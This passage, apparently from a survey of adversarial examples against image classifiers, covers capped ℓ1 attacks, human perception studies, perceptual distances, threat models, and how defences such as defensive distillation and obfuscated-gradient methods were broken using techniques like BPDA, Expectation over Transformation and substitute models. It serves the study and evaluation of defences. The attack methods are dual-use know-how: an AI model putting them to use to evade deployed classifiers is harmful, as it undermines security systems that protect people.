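Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p increased, but it peaked near p = 1.3, and on adversarially trained models that peak was the maximum. Under the linear formula, sparsity would be highest at p = 1.

Duhme and colleagues mainly blame a change of algorithm, since they used one attack at p = 1 and a different one from p = 1.01 upwards. For most models, the attack at p = 1 changed more values than the other attack did at p = 1.01. But the change of algorithm can't fully explain the peak, which lies between p = 1.01 and p = 2, where every run used the same algorithm. The box constraint or the networks' curvature may play a part, or the algorithm may work less well close to p = 1, since they report numerical instability at values even closer to 1. Whatever the cause,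 a low ℓ1 budget doesn't guarantee that a real attack will produce a sparse perturbation.

### Capping each coordinate in ℓ1 attacks

A bound on the ℓ1 norm limits the total change but not how that change is spread across values. Shirian and colleagues tested how much ℓ1 attacks rely on large changes to a few values. They kept the ℓ1 budget B and capped the change to any single value at c, so a perturbation δ had to satisfy ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and the box constraint.

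In the two-pixel example, the smallest ℓ1 perturbation lowers the first pixel by 0.56. If no pixel may change by more than 0.4, the attacker can lower the first pixel by 0.4 and raise the second by 0.2, for an ℓ1 norm of 0.6. This cap reduces the largest change by 29% and raises the ℓ1 norm by only 7%, because changing the second pixel is nearly as effective as changing the first. If the derivative with respect to the second pixel were close to zero, the cap would raise the ℓ1 norm far more or make the attack impossible.

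They ran three existing untargeted attacks (APGD-L1, SLIDE and FMN-L1) on correctly classified pictures. They tested each attack on six standard models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and ImageNet, for 18 settings in total. The main budgets were B = 4 on the CIFAR datasets and B = 20 on ImageNet. A budget of 20 is enough to change 20 of an image's 150,528 values from 0 to 1, or 1,275 of them by 4/255.

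For each setting, the selected cap was the tightest of those tried, from 64/255 down to 2/255, that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. All 18 settings met this condition with a cap of 32/255 or less. At the selected caps, the median setting kept 97% of the uncapped success rate, while its peak change fell by 80% and its effective support nearly tripled.

The 97% partly reflects the selection rule, which excluded any cap that kept less than 95%. How tight the caps could get is more informative. On ResNet-50, APGD-L1 succeeded on 89.0% of the pictures without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255, which lowered the peak change by 97%.

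The cap spread the perturbations over more values even when the ℓ1 total was matched. When the uncapped APGD-L1 attack on ResNet-50 was rerun with the ℓ1 total that each successful capped perturbation had used, the median peak was 0.457, against 0.016 with the cap. The effective support was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it, so even the capped perturbations were concentrated on roughly 1% of the picture's values.

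The cap had to be enforced during the search. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, clipping finished perturbations instead lowered the success rate by 45 percentage points for APGD-L1 and 88 for FMN-L1. Clipping removes part of the change without moving it elsewhere. In the two-pixel example, it would leave the first pixel at 0.4 and the second at 0.3, where c still has the highest score.

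In some settings the cap seemed to help the attack. On the ImageNet vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of the pictures without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. A cap only removes possible perturbations, so the gain must come from an imperfect search. On ResNet-50, a similar gap shrank from 4 percentage points to 2 when the best of five runs was used. "97% of the success rate" therefore means 97% of what these particular attacks achieved in 100 steps.

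The pattern was much less regular for four adversarially trained models, which the researchers tested with APGD-L1 and SLIDE. On a model trained against ℓ1 perturbations, APGD-L1 met the 95% condition at 32/255. On the two models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, it did not meet the condition at any cap. This is plausible because ℓ∞ training teaches a model to withstand small changes to every value, which are the changes a cap still allows. SLIDE met the condition at 4/255 on one of these two models, but this is weak evidence because it had succeeded on only 6% of that model's pictures to begin with, or about 44.

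On ResNet-50, the capped perturbations also scored lower on LPIPS and DISTS, two measures that use neural networks to estimate how different two pictures look. For APGD-L1, the median score fell by 68% on LPIPS and 62% on DISTS. Shirian and colleagues caution that lower scores do not show that the changes are invisible to people.

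## Whether a small norm means an invisible change

Papers on adversarial examples often merge three claims: the perturbation has a small norm, people can't see it, and the true label of the picture hasn't changed. The minimisation problem deals only with the first. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) give the usual reason for using a norm, which is that what people can see is hard to measure. They call the norm a crude proxy.

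A change with a small norm can still be visible. Turning one black pixel white and shifting every value by one brightness level have similar ℓ2 norms, but in a photograph of the night sky the white dot is easy to spot, while nobody would notice the shift.

An invisible change can also have a very large norm. Shifting a 224 × 224 picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but changes every value from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The ℓ2 norm of this change is 388, the largest that the box constraint allows.

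A change can also be visible without changing the true label. A line drawn across a photograph of a pig is obvious, but the photograph still shows a pig. An invisible change almost always leaves the label the same, because people assign the labels by looking. The exceptions are borderline pictures. Suppose someone fades a handwritten 3 into a 5 in 255 steps, with no pixel changing by more than one brightness level per step. No single step is visible, but at some step the answer most people give must change.

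### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a picture can exceed the usual limits on the norm and still look similar to the original, and that a picture within those limits can look different. The limits would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity.

A slight rotation or shift can exceed the norm limits and still leave a picture looking much the same. In two such CIFAR-10 examples, which Sharif and colleagues take from earlier work, the change altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values and had an ℓ2 norm of at least 15.83. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that after slight scaling, rotation and shifting, no picture in the CIFAR-10 test set stayed within the usual ℓp budgets.

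To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant saw 25 pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network, and a third saw pictures meant to fool people as well. The perturbations for the last two groups were about the same size.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
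|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages give the participants' average accuracy. For the 3% result, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, changing about 35 of each digit's 784 pixels, in a photo editor that showed how the network was responding. For the other two norms, an algorithm produced both kinds of picture and steered them towards high or low structural similarity (explained below) to the original.

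These budgets are much larger than most minimum-norm attacks need. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 norm of 6 means a root-mean-square change of about 28 brightness levels per value. That norm is about 18 times the mean of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed for random targets. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit for invisible ℓ2 changes, so they chose 6 by experiment. They showed that these budgets contain pictures that people misread, but an attack won't necessarily find them. They also warn against concluding that the adversarial examples in earlier papers are visible.

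The study also measured only how participants labeled the images, so someone who saw heavy noise on a horse and still answered "horse" counted as correct. The 89% in the ℓ2 row therefore shows that most people could still name the object, but not whether they noticed the noise.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

In one example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A model that still answers "3" is wrong, but a standard robustness test counts the answer as correct if the perturbation is within the budget. The paper calls an image an invariance adversarial example when its true label has changed but the model's prediction hasn't.

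Their algorithm finds such pictures on MNIST by starting with a digit and looking for the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. For the ℓ0 norm, it then divides the difference between the two pictures into clusters of pixels and tries applying only some of the clusters. Turning an 8 into a 3, for instance, mostly requires erasing part of the left side. The researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand.

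Forty people then labelled the perturbed pictures, which were mixed with unaltered digits. A perturbation counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Budget | Label changed, automated | Label changed, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels per success | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 is very large. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture the same grey, and no classifier could then tell the digits apart. Researchers had still used 0.4 as a benchmark, and one defence was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set at that budget. On the 100 automated examples, this model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited examples, the labels matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct,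 but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label even where people would give a new one.

Training a model to resist larger perturbations made this worse. On the automated ℓ0 examples that changed people's answers, an undefended network gave the new label 80% of the time, compared with 27% for a network trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations. Such models can still do well on the MNIST test set because it contains neat, centred digits and few of the in-between shapes that would expose the problem.

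Tramèr and colleagues attribute the conflict to the distance measure. Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a picture's true label. A model that resists perturbations larger than ε* will be wrong about some pictures whose label has changed. If it resists only smaller ones, it may still fail on a picture that is farther from the original but has the same label, such as a slightly rotated copy.

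The conflict would disappear with a distance under which any two pictures with the same label are closer than any two with different labels. But building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because a program with one labelled example of each class could use it to label every new picture correctly, by copying the label of the closest example. This rules out a perfect distance for all pictures, but an attack with a small budget only needs the pictures very close to x to keep x's label.

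The same problem can occur in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 norm of 19, and compared this with random noise of the same norm, which they call imperceptible. The ℓ2 norm can stay this low because a small object covers few pixels. Replacing an object of 20 × 20 pixels, with a typical change of 0.5 per colour value, gives a norm of 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17. Spread over a whole 224 × 224 picture, the same norm is a change of about 11 brightness levels per colour value. These norms are again well above what attacks on ordinary networks need, since Carlini and Wagner's hardest ImageNet targets took a mean norm of 2.22.

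### People's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures

A more common budget is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested people on pictures attacked at this budget. They trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attack succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these pictures, and the three people then labelled the originals.

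The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, and each rater's accuracy fell by at least 21%. The researchers called a picture invalid unless two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack seems to have drawn a recognisable object of another class. Most of the rest showed no clear object.

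From these answers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, which suggests that no model should be expected to reach 100%. The estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and implies that the three raters averaged about 64% on the other 2,629. Some of those errors aren't due to the attack, since the raters also made mistakes on the originals. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only three raters, all from the research team. Bartoldson and colleagues published an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

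Whether a perturbation fools people also depends on the attacked network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which perturbations fooled people more easily when they came from an attack on a robustly trained network. This makes sense because many changes that look like noise to people don't affect such a network's output, so the attacker has to alter something closer to the object itself. The 727 invalid pictures are therefore weak evidence about perturbations of the same size computed on an ordinary network.

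### Whether people notice the change

Asking people to label a picture is different from asking them whether someone has altered it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do the latter, though most of the attacks they test aren't minimum-norm attacks on image classifiers.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. For each limit on the size of the changes, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of face photographs, each showing the original beside the altered version, and said which one was altered or that the two were the same. They did no better than chance when each pixel value changed by at most 4/255, but were right 60.8% of the time when the limit was 8/255.

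How visible a perturbation is at a given budget also depends on how the attack uses that budget. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants compared pictures from four attacks on models that process both images and text. All four attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels. Participants picked out 84% of the pictures from one attack but only about 30% of those from each of two others. They had to select 20 of 40 pictures, all of which were in fact altered, so the average was bound to be 50% and the percentages can only rank the attacks.

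In a separate test, people saw 25 altered and 25 clean pictures one at a time. They flagged 42% of the altered ones at 16 levels and 27.4% at 8 levels. These figures don't show how visible the change was without the rate for clean pictures, because someone who flags both kinds at the same rate can't tell them apart.

The range is even wider for adversarial patches, which confine the perturbation to one region of the picture. *IAP* (2025) reports that 28 participants with a background in machine learning detected one kind of patch 4.2% of the time and another 94.5% of the time.

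The largest of these studies covers attacks with no norm limit, such as recolouring a wall in the background. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) count such an attack as successful if people still give the picture its original label and their average rating of how modified it looks stays within a set tolerance of the rating for real pictures. They tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator, with 346 participants, and none of the six produced imperceptible changes. Dropping the norm limit therefore doesn't make an attack invisible, even when its designers intend to change only what people overlook.

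*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a large, obvious perturbation leaves the model's correct prediction unchanged but stops people from recognising the object. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model stayed at 100% accuracy, while a second recognition program that stood in for people was right about 49% of the time. Only five people took part in the human test, so the evidence about people is limited.

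All these results depend on the viewing conditions. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that noticing a change depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for one. A volunteer comparing two pictures side by side has a much easier task than a moderator who sees only the altered one.

### Distances closer to human vision

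Researchers have proposed several replacements for ℓp norms. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two pictures in small windows. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for one window is

SSIM = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] × [2c / (σ² + σ′²)],

where μ and μ′ are the average brightnesses of the two windows, σ² and σ′² are their variances, and c is their covariance, which is high if light and dark areas fall in the same places. Identical windows score 1.

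Suppose a window has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM score of 0.98. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has about the same ℓ2 norm, but lowers the score to about 0.67. Most people would also judge the noise to be the larger change.

SSIM has usable gradients, but the set of pictures above a given score has no simple shape, so an attack can't use the short formulas that exist for ℓp distances. SSIM can also score similar pictures too low and different pictures too high. Sharif and colleagues report a score of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and its noisy copy.

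Learned distances such as LPIPS pass both pictures through a trained network and compare the network's internal values at several layers. LPIPS weights these differences to match human judgements of similarity. Because the internal values respond to edges and textures, LPIPS can detect a change in texture that hardly affects the pixel norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS instead of a norm to limit an attack. In its study of human perception, LPIPS distances based on AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with people's judgements of the adversarial pictures.

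An attack that minimises LPIPS distance needs gradients through a second network at every step, and its result depends on which network is used. That network can also be fooled. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines invisible changes that reverse such a metric's ranking of which images are more alike, while people's judgement stays the same. This is a particular problem when minimising the distance, because the search will favour images for which LPIPS understates the visible change.

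Colour distances correct a different fault, which is that the norms weight all colour channels equally. Adding ten to the blue values has the same norm as adding ten to the green values, but green contributes about ten times as much to perceived brightness. A colour distance first converts the pixels to coordinates in which equal steps look roughly equal, so an attacker can make larger changes where people are less sensitive to them. The conversion makes the gradients more complicated, and a distance that treats each pixel separately still can't distinguish an even tint from speckle.

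The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats brightness as sand and measures the least work needed to turn one picture into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Shifting a single white pixel on a black background by one position gives a distance of 1, and shifting it by ten positions gives 10. The ℓ2 norm of the change is 1.41 in both cases. Small shifts and rotations therefore give small Wasserstein distances. But computing the distance exactly requires finding the best way to move the sand, and one colour channel of a 224 × 224 picture has about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels to consider. The basic version also requires both pictures to have the same total brightness. The distance can also underrate visible noise, because moving brightness between neighbouring pixels adds little to it.

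The evidence on how well these measures match human vision is mixed. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel p-norm matched human perception for any p from 0 to ∞. Neither did SSIM, the earth mover's distance or distances between the internal values of a deep network. The high correlation for LPIPS comes from a different measure and different pictures, so both results can be right. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues published human ratings of adversarial pictures and used them to evaluate fifteen image-quality measures.

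Sharif and colleagues note that combining measures doesn't necessarily help. If a picture must satisfy both limits, the attack misses every similar-looking picture that either limit wrongly excludes. If it only has to satisfy one, the attack can use every dissimilar picture that either limit wrongly admits.

### Attackers who don't need to hide

Even a perfect measure of visibility would matter only if attackers had to stay invisible. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where this was so, and found no compelling case. They sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

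| The attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Only a version that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Any version that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that must get past both face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | An advertisement in a spam image |
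| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Some attackers don't need to keep their changes invisible. People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping, and a spammer can make a new picture from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to make self-driving cars crash could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, unlike subtly altering the sign, the attack that papers often mention. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

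A defence against small perturbations may do little against an attacker who is free to make large, visible changes. A well-known MNIST defence withstood ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could change only the background of a digit, by any amount. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well, causing an error after a median of six tries. Both attacks were meant to keep the digit readable, but neither tried to hide the change.

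The main reply is that a model should pass the norm test anyway. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a model that fails the test almost certainly lacks robustness to realistic attackers, though passing doesn't imply that robustness. *RobustBench* (2020) likewise calls robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who may make any change that keeps the content may also make a tiny one, so a model that fails against tiny changes fails against this attacker too, provided the attacker knows enough about the model to find them. The test is also precise and repeatable, and needs no human participants.

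This reply works only for perturbation budgets too small to change the true label. At an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4 on MNIST, a good model should sometimes change its answer, so a model can be right without passing the test. Passing can also come with more mistakes on unaltered pictures, as it did for many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed. Those mistakes help an attacker who submits ordinary pictures until one is misclassified.

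Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, partly disagrees with the others. He argues that the number of errors isn't all that matters for security, because an attacker can repeatedly exploit a predictable error even if it almost never occurs by chance. He would choose between models by estimating how often each will face an attack. In a comparison the paper reproduces, one defended model was a better choice than the undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

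## What white-box access assumes

The standard definition assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, called white-box or sometimes "clear-box" access. Few real attackers know that much. The usual justification is that the definition measures a property of the model rather than predicting who will attack it.

### What the attacker knows and what the algorithm uses

In full, the attacker knows:

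- the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect,
- the value of every parameter,
- the preprocessing, such as resizing or rescaling before the first layer,
- the training method and the training data,
- any defence, including extra steps meant to remove or detect perturbations.

An attack algorithm uses much less, mainly the architecture, parameters and preprocessing. These are enough to compute the logits of any image and their gradients with respect to the pixels, which is nearly all the usual algorithms need. The minimisation problem does not involve the training data, because networks with the same architecture and parameters give the same logits however they were trained. Training details help mainly when the parameters are secret, since the attacker can then train a similar network and attack that one.

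An attacker who overlooks a preprocessing step solves the problem for the wrong function. If a photo service averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels before classifying, a perturbation that brightens two pixels in each block and darkens the other two by the same amount has no effect, even if it works on the network alone.

Some classifiers also make random choices each time they run, such as shifting the picture by a few pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of these choices but not the values drawn. For example, the attacker might know that four shifts are equally likely, but not which one the classifier will use next.

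A gradient from a single draw can then point the wrong way. Suppose brightening a certain pixel changes the target's lead at a rate of +5 under one of the four shifts and −2 under each of the others. The average rate is −0.25, so darkening the pixel is better, but an attacker who tried only the first shift would brighten it. Athalye and colleagues therefore average the gradient over many draws at each step, a method they call Expectation over Transformation.

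A randomised classifier doesn't have a single top-1 prediction, so the attacker needs a rule for how often the attack has to work. In one test, Athalye and colleagues also applied a strict rule that counted a picture as correctly classified if the true label came up even once in several runs.

### Grey-box and black-box access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). It also divides black-box attacks on classifiers by what the model returns.

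| Access | What the attacker has | How the attacker can search |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full knowledge of the model | Exact gradients |
| Grey-box | Partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters | Gradients of a similar model |
| Black-box, score-based | Logits or probabilities for submitted pictures | Gradients estimated from changes in the scores |
| Black-box, decision-based | Only the predicted label for submitted pictures | Trial steps along the decision boundary |

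NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a model. That is far too few to estimate the derivative for each input value of an ImageNet image separately, so these techniques must rely on much rougher information about how to change the image.

The boundaries between the levels are loose. One of NIST's examples of a grey-box attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. This attacker has everything needed for the minimisation problem, and NIST's section on white-box evasion assumes knowledge of only the architecture and parameters. Athalye and colleagues avoid the names of the levels and recommend listing what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker can query the model and whether the model returns logits or only the top label.

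### Why researchers assume so much

The targeted distance depends only on the classifier, the picture, the target and the norm, so it is the same for every attacker. Keeping the parameters secret makes the small perturbations harder to find but doesn't move any decision boundary.

An attack can overestimate this distance but never underestimate it. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who guesses might produce t with a perturbation of size 0.6, when 0.437 is enough. More knowledge can't make the estimate worse, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack.

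The other reason comes from security. According to NIST, researchers analyse white-box attacks mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate defences. Similarly, cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. A leaked key is easy to replace, but a model whose defence depends on keeping its details secret needs a new defence once they leak. A randomised classifier's random draws are the closest thing it has to a key, which is a good reason to hide only those from the attacker.

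Athalye and colleagues accept that some details may stay secret. They think a convincing threat model (a statement of what the attacker knows and may do) should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. But they reject artificial limits on computing power, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one hasn't made the model more robust.

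### How defensive distillation hid the gradients

Even complete access doesn't guarantee useful gradients. The best-known example is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed as a defense for any ordinary classification network. In the first tests, it cut attacks' success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

The method uses a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before computing the probabilities. It has four steps:

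1. Train a first network with the temperature set to a high value, such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training pictures and record its probabilities, for example 80% "seven" and 20% "one".
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

During training, the second network has to produce very large logits to make up for the division by 100. The last step removes the division, but the logits stay large. Multiplying the logits in the cat, dog and truck example by 100 gives 200, 100 and −100, so the softmax probability of "truck" is about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. Its gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows this gradient doesn't change the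 input.

Multiplying all logits by 100, however, does not move the decision boundaries. The gap between two logits becomes 100 times as large, but the same small change in the pixels also reduces it by 100 times as much, so the distance to the boundary stays the same.

Carlini and Wagner showed that the apparent robustness came from weaknesses in the earlier attacks. Their attack uses logits instead of probabilities, and it succeeded on 100% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Dividing the logits by T again was enough to make Szegedy and colleagues' method work. This didn't fix the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

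Attacks that use logits can fail too. An older ℓ0 attack, which picks pixels by their effect on the logits, also failed on distilled networks. It gives changes in the logit of a very unlikely label the same weight as changes in the logit of a likely one, and large logits make this flaw worse.

In the original tests, higher temperatures gave more protection. On MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, temperature and average distance were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

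Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. For random targets on MNIST, distillation raised the mean ℓ2 norm of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2, which supports their conclusion. On CIFAR-10 it raised the mean from 0.33 to 0.60. That increase is less negligible, although a norm of 0.60 still amounts to a root-mean-square change of under three brightness levels per color value.

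### Obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation turned out to be one of many defences that mainly obstructed the attacker's gradients. When a defence's design causes this problem, Athalye and colleagues call it "obfuscated gradients". They describe three forms and a way to overcome each.

**Shattered gradients** don't exist or are wrong, often because the defence includes a step such as rounding. Take the toy network from the beginning, with logit 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and round each pixel to the nearest tenth first. At x₁ = 0.62 and x₂ = 0.4, a tiny change to x₁ doesn't change the logit, so the derivative is zero. An attacker can instead run the network with the rounding but compute the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. This gives a derivative of 6, and raising x₁ by 0.1 does raise the logit by 0.6. Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable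 Approximation. It can replace any step that causes this problem with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

**Stochastic gradients** come from random choices inside the defence. The remedy is to average over draws, as described above.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when a defence processes the picture in a long loop before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so a hundred steps with a derivative of 0.5 each scale the gradient by about 10⁻³⁰. The attacker can avoid backpropagating through the loop by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

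"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust under white-box access, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

| Method | Obstacle to gradients | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
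|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
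| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the datasets and budgets differ. Cascade adversarial training, for example, faced about half the ℓ∞ budget of the other CIFAR-10 methods. Some papers also combined their method with adversarial training, but the table shows the method alone. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed for detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence.

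Several of the original papers had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. The paper on random resizing and padding called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over random draws reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. PixelDefend had ruled out an attack through the whole system because it required too much computation and the gradients vanished. The approximate backward pass avoided both problems.

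Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of bad gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on fewer than 100% of the pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

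None of these could happen if the white-box attack always found the best perturbation. The original thermometer encoding paper already contained a warning, because perturbations transferred from another network reduced accuracy well below the level that the paper's own white-box attack reached. An attack could pass all five checks and still miss many adversarial examples, so passing them doesn't prove that the gradients are sound.

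### What evaluations ask for now

Both episodes changed how researchers test defences. The main lesson is to use an adaptive attack, which somebody designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. A standard set of attacks isn't enough, because the defence's designers have to argue that no attack works, and a single successful one proves them wrong.

Two years after the ICLR study, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented another 13 defences with attacks adapted to each. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which cites this work, still describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. It calls for strong adaptive attacks in every evaluation, and its definition of white-box access includes knowledge of the defence.

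Athalye and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and keeping the best result for each picture. If two attacks each break 60 of 100 pictures, with 30 in common, the model withstands both attacks on only 10 pictures, so its accuracy is 10%. Each attack reported separately would give an accuracy of 40%.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

One objection is that hardly anyone outside research attacks a model in this way. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

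Apruzzese and colleagues searched the public AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then examined data from a security company, looking at webpages that its deep-learning phishing detector was uncertain about. According to NIST's account of the study, 100 of 4,600 such pages were adversarial examples, though the researchers' slides give about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

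This sample includes only pages that left the detector uncertain. A minimum-norm perturbation would probably show up there, since it stops right at the decision boundary, but a page that an attacker had used gradients to push far past the boundary would not. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The second part of the objection is that an attacker faces a whole system, not a single model. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as those that rely on many queries, and the delayed response gives the attacker little feedback. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that research often studies models in isolation,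 although in practice they belong to larger pipelines. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for network intrusion detection software, which its designers never meant outsiders to query.

Skilled people may not need gradients. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, both relying only on their knowledge of the field.

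Carlini and Wagner call full access a "conservative and realistic assumption" because an attacker who can query a model can train a substitute on its answers, attack the substitute with exact gradients and transfer the result to the original. NIST describes a similar demonstration against a commercial product, in which researchers trained a shadow model of Proofpoint's email protection and used what they learned to evade the real system.

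The assumption holds for systems that use publicly released weights unchanged, because anyone can download the weights and compute gradients. NIST notes that organisations increasingly rely on pre-trained models, either directly or after further training on their own data. Further training changes the weights, so an attacker who downloads the originals has a similar model, not the target itself.

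An attacker can also run much the same search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, instead of using gradients to compute which changes look promising. This normally takes more trials than a gradient attack, but it can exploit the same weaknesses.

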